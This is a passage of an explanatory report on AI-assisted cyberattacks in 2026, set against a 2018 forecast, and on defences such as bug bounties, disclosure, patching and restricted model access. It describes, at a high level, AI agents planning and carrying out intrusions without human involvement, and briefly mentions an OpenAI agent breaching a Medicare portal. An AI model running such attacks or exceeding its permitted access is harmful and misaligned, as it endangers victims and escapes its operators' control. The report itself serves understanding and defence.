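A fuzzer like the one in the WannaLaugh story would probably have missed this flaw because, like Bookslip's privacy flaw, it caused no crash. The programmer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted the rules' purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that models are good at finding this sort of contradiction because they can infer what the programmer meant.

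The same analysts observed state-backed groups using AI models. One North Korean group sent a model thousands of repetitive requests about known flaws and checked exploits for them, which would have been impractical by hand. Other attackers experimented with giving a model a digest of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities so that it would review code more like an expert. This resembles the 2018 report's idea of learning from past vulnerabilities. But attackers most often used models as other users do, to look things up and fix problems.

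### Autumn 2026

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers Google's next findings, in which attackers took over a cloud resource and had AI agents plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. However, Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that when Google published those findings in September, it had still not seen a fully autonomous attack system used on real targets.

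On 16 November, Google reported a fully automated AI cyberattack. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system combined several AI agents to watch for patches to widely used software, write exploits for the flaws that the patches revealed, and run them without human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. The victims seem to have been mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state.

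Other attackers relied on software that anyone could download. An FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), described the misuse of one free testing tool since at least August. Some intrusions took under three hours from picking a target to gaining privileged access, and the attackers needed little technical skill. They took the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. An attack on a backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers. These attacks were less automated than the one Google found, since people still chose the targets and supervised the work, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

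The UK's NCSC published its assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as having seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with reports from organisations in several sectors. According to Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026), some of these attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders access they could use later.

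This seems to conflict with what officials had been telling reporters. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, reported that experts had seen a surge in flaws discovered but no corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if AI-assisted attacks grew quickly from a small base, or partly replaced manual attacks. Victims may also take weeks to notice and report an intrusion.

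The most dramatic figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Nippon.com mentions a belief, rather than a finding, that AI played a part in many of them. The regulator counts reports rather than attacks, and a single break-in at a firm that stores data for others could produce dozens of reports.

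On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from one tool to the whole class of such tools. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says these campaigns have been under way since at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. (American agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. A few days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had mentioned "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools, also without giving a number.

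### How investigators tell that AI was involved

Victims usually have no direct record of whether an attacker used AI. If somebody sends Bookslip a title with the right ending, the library receives the same characters whether a person or a model wrote them. Investigators therefore have to rely on other evidence, some of which is much more reliable than the rest.

Anthropic had the best kind of evidence in 2025, because the attackers used its own service and it could read their exchanges with the model. This leaves little doubt that AI was involved, although identifying the people behind the accounts is a separate problem. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account, and no company can see what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

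In May, Google had only the exploit itself to examine, since it does not believe the criminals used its model Gemini. Its "high confidence" came from the code, which was tidy, followed textbook conventions and had explanatory notes throughout, as if for a student. The most convincing clue is a made-up severity score in the code. Experts normally assign such a score once a flaw is known, so this one should not have had any. A criminal has no obvious reason to invent a score, whereas models often make up plausible details.

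These clues show that a model probably wrote the exploit, but not that a model found the flaw, because a criminal could have found it by hand and then asked for help with the code. Google thinks AI helped with both. Its published account supports the claim about discovery mainly by arguing that models are good at finding flaws of this type, which is only suggestive. The case supports the warning about automated exploits either way, but it supports the comparison with a search for flaws only if AI also helped find this one.

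Stylistic clues are also becoming less useful. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro it was now safe to assume that every attacker used AI in some way. If so, investigators learn little from finding model-written code after a break-in, because they can't tell from it whether AI ran the attack or tidied up a script.

In the November case, the attackers had left a server exposed, and investigators found the system on it, along with data taken from victims. This is strong evidence that the system existed and that somebody used it, but weaker evidence that every theft happened without human help, because a person could also have worked from the same server. The guess that the operators spoke Russian rests on Russian comments in the code, including an instruction in a settings file to enter access keys there, "not in the chat". That comment sounds like a chatbot talking to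 its user, so a model may have written it. A Russian-speaking user would still be the most likely explanation, but that would not show which country the person worked for.

Victims mostly have to infer AI use from the attacker's behaviour. The FBI lists three signs: decisions made faster than a person could make them, failed requests corrected and resent almost at once, and immediate use of newly found credentials. Speed alone is weak evidence, since the 1988 worm was also fast. Correcting a failed request is better evidence because an ordinary script usually moves on to the next item in its list. The FBI also warns that attackers can disguise their tools, and that network addresses used in an attack may since have passed to harmless users.

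Errors are likely in both directions. Some attacks by fast but ordinary scripts are probably counted as AI attacks. NCSC finds the current AI tools noisy and easy to detect but warns that future ones may be stealthier, so a slow AI-run intrusion could be recorded as a human one or not recorded at all. Because AI attacks are this hard to recognise and no count has been published, the reported "marked rise" is good evidence that they increased but poor evidence of how much.

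### WannaLaugh against the record

| | WannaLaugh | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Fuzzers guided by neural networks | General-purpose models that read and write code |
| First users | Large companies and some governments | AI companies and their partners |
| Delay before criminals had it | A year or two | From a few weeks to about 18 months, depending on the tool |
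| Flaws | Dozens of new exploits | Mostly known flaws, and at least one new one |
| Victims | Owners of gadgets and older phones and laptops | Mostly organisations with systems on the internet |
| Harm | Hundreds of millions of infected devices | Hundreds of organisations in one campaign |

The story was wrong about the details of the technique. None of these cases involved a fuzzer steered by a neural network, which is unsurprising because free ordinary fuzzers worked better. Criminals adopted something closer to the report's general description of AI that learns from past flaws and writes exploits.

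The story was mostly right about who would have the technology first. Google's Big Sleep found its first real flaw in November 2024, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before anyone else. But the story did not include spies, and a state-backed group was running AI-led intrusions in 2025, before the criminals' zero-day came to light.

The 2018 estimate of the delay, "a year or two", looks accurate for a capability that begins inside companies but much too long for one that begins in public. Google's report of the zero-day came 18 months after Big Sleep's first find, in the middle of that range, though the criminals may have had the ability for some time before Google caught them. The free testing tool came out in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August. Its developer had published it for everyone, so nobody had to copy it from a large company. The developer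 withdrew it in October, but copies stayed in circulation.

The 2018 report was less accurate about timing. It covered technology that seemed plausible by about February 2023, but Big Sleep found its first flaw 21 months later.

Attackers have mostly managed without new flaws. The system that Google found in November used only flaws that already had patches. The one hint of a change is a rise in exploited zero-days. According to Otto, Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would come about once in 37 years. They don't turn up independently, since attackers that month used two flaws in the same print-management software together, and one month is little data. Still, the rise is probably real. The count doesn't establish whether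 AI caused the rise, because it includes every exploited zero-day, however the attackers found it.

The part of the story about missing patches holds up best. The system that Google found in November depended on them, and Verizon's figures suggest that it had plenty of targets. The reports mention websites, cloud services, banks and government bodies as victims, rather than the story's heating controls and old phones. Some of the weaknesses were also not missing patches, such as NCSC's examples of a forgotten access key and an interface left unprotected, which the owner has to notice without any update from the maker.

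The *scale of harm* is far below the story's. In the story, WannaLaugh made tens of millions of people pay €300 each, or €3 billion for every ten million victims. In the worst case for which the FBI's November alert gives a number of people, attackers took data from 67,000, about 150 times fewer than ten million. Losing personal data is also a different harm from losing the use of a phone. Riley describes a campaign in which attackers hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that models had probably helped to write. By comparison, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017 without any AI. The figures for malicious AI use do not resemble an epidemic, but they are early, since NCSC dates the marked rise only from September and agencies have not published totals.

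The extortion case of August 2025 suggests one reason. WannaLaugh's makers sent everyone the same modest demand, whereas that criminal chose a few organisations and had the model decide how much to demand from each. This fits the 2018 report's analysis better than its WannaLaugh story. If AI makes it easier to study each victim, a criminal can earn more from 17 tailored demands than from many identical ones, while attracting less attention.

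### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The NCSC believes AI has sped up familiar attacks. In its November assessment, it reported that attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents had used ordinary tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents added speed, thoroughness, quick learning from failure and low cost. The agency concluded that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it also expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

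This is probably an accurate description of that autumn's attacks. NCSC hears from victims across many sectors and has no product to sell. The FBI's account and most of Google's are consistent with its description. The one exception is the zero-day in May, which may never have worked on a victim.

This should not be very comforting, though. Cost was central to the 2018 argument, which held that people carry out an attack once it becomes cheap enough, however old the method. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, making much the same point, that people can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable. Novelty also depends on who is using the tools. They may give an experienced intruder nothing new, but the FBI describes people with minimal technical expertise running complex attacks on several targets at once, a capability that is entirely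 new to them.

A week after its assessment, NCSC sounded more alarmed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency calling the Zero Energy results "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two statements are consistent because in November NCSC was describing what attackers had done, largely with cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access, and in December it was describing what the strongest models could do in a test with their safeguards off.

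Attackers also had little reason to try anything harder. Google's analysts think working from a patched flaw may be more efficient than looking for a new one, because there is less material to examine. If the analysts are right, attackers have used few new flaws because the old ones still work, and their AI models may be able to find more new flaws than they have needed so far.

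## Proposed defences: finding and fixing flaws first

Most of the flaws that attackers exploited in autumn 2026 already had patches. In principle, defenders can stop such attacks by finding each flaw first, fixing it and getting the fix onto people's machines. Brundage and colleagues listed several ways to do this. Some were ordinary practice by 2018, but they listed others as questions for further research and did not claim to know that those would work.

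The list is easy to misread because the flaws it refers to are often in AI systems. Bookslip's missing length check is a flaw in ordinary software. A face-recognition system that mistakes a man in patterned glasses for somebody else has an AI flaw, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The proposal on "AI 0-day" disclosure covers flaws like the second, although it sounds like a plan for AI to report zero-days in programs like Bookslip.

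| Measure | Status in the 2018 report | Where the flaws are |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | In use for software, to explore for AI | Both |
| Fuzzing by software makers | In use | Ordinary software |
| Coordinated disclosure | In use for software, to explore for AI | Both |
| Automatic patching | In use | Ordinary software |
| Red teaming | In use for software, to extend to AI | Both |
| Formal verification | To explore for AI | AI systems, though the examples are ordinary software |
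| Forecasting attack capabilities | To explore | Concerns what attackers can do |
| AI defences as a public good | To explore | Mostly ordinary software |

### Bounties and fuzzing

A bug bounty is a payment to anyone who finds a flaw and reports it privately. If Bookslip's maintainers offered €500 for a serious flaw, the student who noticed the crash would have a reason to spend a weekend working out its cause. Bounties work best when flaws are hard to find and reports are easy to check. But with a chatbot, anyone could produce a plausible report in a minute, and a volunteer might then need hours to find out it was nonsense. curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026 for this reason.

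The reports have since improved from mostly "slop" to high quality, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But good reports also make work for maintainers, who have to fix the flaws.

Brundage and colleagues also asked whether companies would pay for reports of flaws in AI systems. Some now do, including Google, which extended its bounties to generative AI in 2023. Companies have also published policies on disclosing flaws. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic's models find in other people's software, and the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that outsiders report to it. The 2018 report also asked what counts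 as a patch for an AI system, which is still unclear. For example, KataGo's developers trained the Go program against an attack that used a ring of stones, but an attack with a slightly different ring beat it.

Software makers were already fuzzing their own products in 2018, and the authors thought companies could easily make more use of AI to find flaws before their adversaries did. This suggestion has been put into practice more fully than any of their others, as the results from Firefox and Linux show.

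### Red teams and forecasts

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems with permission, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a blue team defends them. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to use red teams extensively. They also suggested exercises in which AI helps the attackers. These would resemble the Cyber Grand Challenge but cover a wider range of attacks, including deceiving people and exploiting flaws other than memory errors. They wanted to learn how much skill such attacks take and how well they work.

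AISI's simulated networks partly fulfil this suggestion, but they have not yet included a blue team. Tests on them have also shown that an attack exercise can cost no more than a few hundred dollars. An organisation benefits from such an exercise only if it fixes what the red team finds. Attackers can also get hold of the testing software, as happened with the free tool they were misusing by August 2026.

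The 2018 report proposed forecasting so that defenders would have time to prepare for attackers' new abilities. It asked for predictions of how AI would improve attacks, and for more rigorous tracking of progress. Such tracking now exists, and AISI estimates that task length doubles every 4.7 months, or grows nearly sixfold in a year. Prediction has gone less well, since AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. Even an accurate forecast may not give enough warning, because replacing an old payroll system can easily take longer than a year.

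### Proving that a flaw is absent

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking each step. For Bookslip, the specification might require that no title of any length changes memory outside the 40 characters set aside for it. The proof would cover every possible title, including a harmful one that a fuzzer could miss even after trying a billion.

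Brundage and colleagues gave two examples of complex systems that people had formally verified, both ordinary software. The first, seL4, is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system. Researchers needed about 20 person-years, including work on their tools, to prove that its roughly 8,700 lines of C met their specification. At the same rate, Wireshark's 4.3 million lines would take almost 10,000 person-years. The second, CompCert, is a C compiler. Researchers who found hundreds of bugs in other C compilers also tested CompCert, using about six years of computer time, and found no wrong translations by the part that had a proof.

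A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If Bookslip's specification requires it to send borrowing histories to the address on the slip, the program can be proved correct and still have the privacy flaw. Verifying AI systems is even harder, because nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a particular face. Many participants in the 2017 workshop doubted that formal verification would work for modern AI, though the report recommended further research.

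Verified code now runs in some small but important places, such as the encryption routines in Firefox and Chrome, but most software has not been verified. Systems like AlphaProof, which write proofs that a computer can check, could greatly reduce the labour of verification. People would still have to decide what each program must not do.

### A head start for defenders

The 2018 report asked which institutions, if any, could distribute AI-based defences widely enough to favour defenders. It said governments and major corporations would probably protect themselves, and expressed more concern about individuals, small businesses, poorer states, and companies slow to adopt new technology. Those groups would need defences built into common products or sold cheaply, probably by technology giants or non-profit organisations.

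Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the largest publicly described attempt to find and fix flaws first. It gave partners early access to Mythos Preview on the assumption that they could fix many flaws before attackers had an equally good model. The named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, four times as many as before.

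According to Anthropic, several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. These figures come from participants and don't measure how many attacks the work prevented.

The village library has no access to Mythos Preview, but if Bookslip used curl, the library would benefit when somebody fixed a flaw in curl. A programme for large organisations can serve as a public good in this way. That depends on the volunteers who maintain shared software, who receive much less of the funding than the search for flaws does. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Credits can pay for a model to find flaws and draft patches, but not for a maintainer to check the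 patches.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet dealt with this more directly by having its engineers do the checking. The AI Cyber Challenge had earlier put public money into systems that write patches.

### More reports than fixes

Anthropic's counts for open-source software show how far fixing flaws has fallen behind finding them. The May figures are from the launch of its public dashboard, and the November figures are from its latest count.

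| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic alone and patched about three. Some of the backlog is recent. By convention, finders usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so a flaw reported in October was not yet overdue for a patch in early November.

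Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Anthropic's May update. The 4,458 unpatched flaws average between six and seven per project. If two volunteers fixed that many one after another, at two weeks each, they would need about 13 weeks, slightly more than the 90 days. Many of the flaws are less serious and may need less time, but other people send reports too. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

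VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated this figure for a wider readership. Garrity had already noticed this mismatch between the dashboard and the detailed list in September. The German article *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not the list marks it as "fixed". The dashboard's figure is therefore the better measure of patches.

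Companies fixing their own code have been much faster. Customers of a security tool that Anthropic released in spring 2026 used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't need to persuade a stranger that the flaw was real. This suggests that the shortage is mainly of people with the time and authority to change the code, rather than of ideas for how to fix it.

Checking reports before sending them also matters. Cornelißen's small service found 120 flaws in 15 projects and attached evidence that maintainers could reproduce, and 80% of the flaws were fixed. Cornelißen has a stake in that comparison, and it is easier to be careful with 120 reports than with 5,000. Still, a maintainer who gets reproducible evidence has less work left to do.

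Since October, Anthropic has let projects opt in to free scans and receive the results without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as intended for projects that already keep up with serious reports, so it offers little to those that can't.

Some volunteers have paused their work. The security team at the OpenJS Foundation, which supports software written in JavaScript, closed from 17 September to 6 October, after curl took a summer break. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that no emergency arose during those weeks. The team published 34 vulnerabilities in September, its highest monthly total, although it worked for only the first 16 days.

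### When secrets don't keep

Coordinated disclosure works only if a flaw stays secret while the maker prepares a patch. That is less likely when many people run similar models on the same code. VulnCheck had already described cases in which several researchers reported the same flaw. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of duplicates marked in Anthropic's list rose from two to 1,670. The jump is so sudden that it may partly reflect a change in record-keeping, but it is consistent with more researchers finding the same flaws. If honest researchers keep doing so, criminals can probably find some of those flaws too, and keeping a flaw secret for 90 days then protects users less than it used to.

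curl has already given up some secrecy. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. This saves the maintainers work and lets anyone help with the fix, but attackers can read the reports as well. For minor flaws that seems a reasonable exchange.

Anthropic shows that it holds findings it can't yet publish by publishing a fingerprint of each one, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string. When the details come out, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The fingerprints don't help maintainers fix the flaws any faster.

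### If nobody installs the patch

Finding a flaw may seem useless, or even harmful, if nobody installs the fix. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and deSouza writes that most organisations couldn't fix every vulnerability even before AI added to the number. A patch also shows attackers where to look, as it did for the automated system that Google found in November 2026.

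Suppose 1,000 libraries use Bookslip. If nobody publishes a patch, there is a chance *p* that a criminal finds the flaw independently and robs them all. If the volunteers publish one, a share *u* of the libraries doesn't install it, and there is a chance *q* that a criminal learns of the flaw from the patch and robs those libraries. Publishing reduces the expected number of robberies if

*u* × *q* < *p*.

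If *p* is 10% and *q* is 80%, publishing helps only if fewer than 12.5% of the libraries fail to install the patch. If AI raises *p* to 60%, publishing helps as long as fewer than 75% fail to install it. So the objection becomes weaker as criminals get better at finding flaws on their own, because keeping a flaw secret then protects the libraries less.

For most flaws, *q* is probably far below 80%. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the fixes may have arrived in time, or other attacks may have gone unnoticed, so the low count is weak evidence for any of these explanations. It does count against the idea that publishing a patch usually leads to an attack.

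Installing patches is hardly a problem for some software. Cloudflare can fix its own servers without any action by its customers, and Firefox normally updates itself. If a company finds a flaw before releasing a program, users have no patch to install. The 2018 report already listed automatic patching by software makers among existing defences, where "automatic" refers to installing the patch. Google's CodeMender instead automates writing patches, which is little help to a library that never installs them.

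The objection is strongest for old phones, household gadgets and industrial machines whose makers no longer issue updates. For these devices, *u* is close to 100%, so publishing a flaw informs attackers and protects almost nobody. DeSouza recommends other protections for equipment that can't be patched, such as isolating it from the rest of the network. A hospital may have staff who can do that, but the owner of an old internet-connected camera probably won't know to. Most of WannaLaugh's victims were in that position.

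### The cost of haste

Installing patches faster has its own risks. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, lists four disruptions in six days in November 2026: a Microsoft outage on the 12th, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration that stopped flights across the United States on the 13th, trouble at several large banks on the 16th, and an outage of a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) on the 17th.

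The evidence that patching caused the outages varies by case. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a similar explanation for the banks, but McAfee traces it to a newspaper report with three anonymous sources. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) collects official explanations that are mundane, such as a router, a network upgrade and a software release. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

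Only the NSA's case has an explanation from a named official, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole week's outages to AI-found flaws. The general risk is easier to establish. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems that weren't designed for today's threats.

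Even careful patching becomes risky when an organisation installs enough patches. Suppose it installs 100 a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage. It has about a 10% chance of at least one outage in the year. With five times as many patches, the chance rises to 39%, and if skipping tests also doubles the risk from each patch, it reaches 63%. These rates are invented, but they show that installing more patches can add as much risk as rushing them.

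An organisation can limit the damage from a bad patch by installing it on a few machines first and waiting a day before updating the rest. deSouza also suggests backing up each critical process with one that runs on different technology, so that a bad update can't stop both. These precautions cost money, and the delay gives attackers another day. That may be worse than the risk of an outage if attackers already exploit the flaw, but it seldom is for a minor flaw on a payroll server. Organisations therefore need severity ratings they can trust, and Claude often rates flaws as more severe than the maintainers do.

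Clayton said on 22 November that Americans should expect more outages as companies and agencies modernise old systems, but he called the upgrades necessary, according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026). The emergency fix at the end of the WannaLaugh story was a much worse version of this problem.

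## Proposed defences: limiting who has the capability

Keeping dangerous tools away from attackers could help protect people whose devices can't be patched, such as owners of old phones whose makers no longer issue updates. Brundage and colleagues listed several ways to try this. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Companies could let customers use a model without giving them a copy. Trusted organisations could share hazardous results only among themselves, and governments could monitor computing hardware or change the law.

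The authors raised all of these defences as questions for further research and did not expect them to work completely. Some people would ignore the restrictions, and well-resourced attackers could steal code through espionage. The authors were more hopeful about stopping less capable attackers, even with restrictions that would fail against a spy agency.

### From a vague description to a working model

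In 2018 most AI researchers published their work openly, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues stressed that this helps researchers build on each other's results, but pointed out that it also gives malicious people better tools. Their diagram of the trade-off runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps that people can read but a computer can't run), to source code, trained models and tutorials. Each step lowers the skill others need to copy the result.

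Suppose a company has built a system that finds flaws like the one in Bookslip:

| What the company shares | What a copier still has to do |
|---|---|
| A vague description | Work out the method, write the code, collect data and train the model |
| Pseudocode | Write the code, collect data and train the model |
| Source code without the settings that make it work well | Find good settings, collect data and train the model |
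| Source code, a trained model and a tutorial | Download it and follow the instructions |

Honest people face the same obstacles. Bookslip's two volunteers could follow a tutorial, but they could hardly rebuild the system from a vague description. A rival could still learn from that description that such a system is possible.

Risk assessment before publication means working out what would happen if a capability became widely available, and then deciding how much to share. Security researchers were already doing this in 2018, often publishing a demonstration of a flaw instead of a working exploit. The 2018 report described possible institutions that would hold back an AI paper until defences were ready, while ensuring that the researchers still got credit for being first. The report also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, so it called for anyone who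 withheld results to give their reasons publicly.

Anthropic made such a judgement in its work on cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. When Anthropic's researchers later found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet, the company withheld the methods.

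Withholding a method makes a result harder to check, because outsiders can't run the code or examine the proof. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green says the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

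### Using a model without holding it

Under *central access licensing*, customers send requests to a provider's data centre and receive only the answers, not the code or the trained model. Companies were already selling image recognition this way in 2018. Brundage and colleagues noted that the provider can limit how fast a customer uses the system, forbid malicious use in the contract, and charge for each use. They compared the charge to an old proposal for a small tax on e-mails, which ordinary users would barely notice but which could make spam unprofitable.

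In the earlier example, an automated search cost €50 and the village library's records sold for €200. If the provider raised its price to €250, nobody would make money by stealing the records. But the volunteers would also have to pay €250 to look for the flaw first, and the higher price would not deter a criminal who expected a ransom of €100,000.

The leading American companies now offer their strongest models mainly as hosted services with usage rules. These rules did not prevent the spying campaign of 2025, although hosting the model let Anthropic see what the attackers were doing. Attackers who use illegally resold access, as some did in autumn 2026, are not party to the provider's contract.

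The 2018 report also discusses how well a provider could tell whether a use was malicious. This is very difficult when the use is finding flaws. A volunteer and a snoop might send identical requests to check Bookslip for missing length checks, and the provider could not then refuse the snoop without also refusing the volunteer.

One defence is to vet customers instead of individual requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra in September, although the model had reached what the company called a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. At first, only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities, while ordinary customers could use Astra for other work. Vetting therefore lets a company sell a model widely while restricting some of its capabilities.

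Vetted access also resembles the 2018 proposal for trusted sharing. Brundage and colleagues suggested that capabilities well suited to automated hacking might go only to organisations that met certain conditions, such as good security routines. Members might also agree to random inspections by each other or by an outside body they all accepted. The proposal was modelled on existing centres where companies exchange information about attacks. In OpenAI's scheme, as in Anthropic's early access for software maintainers, the developer offers access and can withdraw it. This is simpler to arrange but gives the developer much more power than the other members.

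Vetting may also leave out people who need the help. A bank can show that it has a security team and a good reason to test its systems, but Bookslip's volunteers may have only an e-mail address and a page of code. Conditions strict enough to exclude criminals with false identities could easily exclude the volunteers too.

Keeping a model on the provider's computers doesn't fully protect it from copying. The 2018 report warned that outsiders might reproduce a model's abilities by studying its outputs, and raised the question of how much limiting the number of requests would help. Such limits would also hinder customers with a lot of legitimate work. A spy agency might also steal the trained model, a concern the report raised about code.

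Central access also concentrates power. Some participants in the Oxford workshop thought this was the biggest threat from AI, although the 2018 report excluded such broad effects from its scope. An employee or the company itself could deliberately misuse a model that few outsiders can inspect. Companies can also cause harm by accident, as OpenAI did when its agent breached the Medicare portal. Restricting strong models to a few companies would not have prevented that breach, because OpenAI would be one of those companies.

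### Models that anyone can download

Brundage and colleagues asked whether people without access to the technology would be too far behind to develop it themselves. In 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so restricting the closed models delays wide access to a given ability but doesn't prevent it.

AISI estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if open-weight models were six months behind the best closed models, they would be able to complete tasks roughly 40% as long. When the best closed model could do work that takes an expert 12 hours, anyone could download a model that could do about five hours of such work, and six months later anyone could download one that could do 12.

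Six months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws, but the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests that many would still be open afterwards. Many attackers also don't need the best model, and no restriction on Astra would have affected the autumn attacks that used cheap open-weight models.

A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so its best opportunity to limit misuse is before release. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to do this by curbing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the curbs in October along with the model, as fears grew that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. The company released the weights on 4 November.

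Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

| Version | Score on the hacking test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% | 67% |
| K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% | 9.5% |
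| K3.1 Pro without it | 81% | 19% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, so it did reduce the model's capability. But the new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. In AISI's tests, the released model performed comparably to the closed model Claude Mythos 5.

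This is probably because hacking skill comes largely from general training in coding and reasoning, as it seems to have for Mythos Preview. Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as a rival to the top American models on coding. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot also gave the model substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming to bring its hacking score back near 33%.

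Maier considers it unusual for a launch announcement to explain how the developer measured and reduced a model's ability to write exploits. Other developers could easily copy the practice, since it happens before release and needs no monitoring of users. But reducing this ability also hinders defenders, who write exploits to find out which flaws matter most. Each restriction also applies to only one model. Attackers can choose any open-weight model, so the capability available to them depends on the developer that removes the least.

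### Hardware and law

Since models are easy to copy, governments might find it easier to track the computers that train them. Brundage and colleagues compared this with monitoring nuclear material and chemical plants under arms agreements. They knew of no major public effort to survey the world's computing hardware, and thought a shared database could show who was likely to have strong AI for attack or defence. Any enforceable limit on how people use the hardware would also need such a database. They weren't sure which hardware to include, since video game consoles made up a large share of the world's computing power but had little to do with AI. They also worried that publishing the totals might encourage a wasteful race to own the most hardware.

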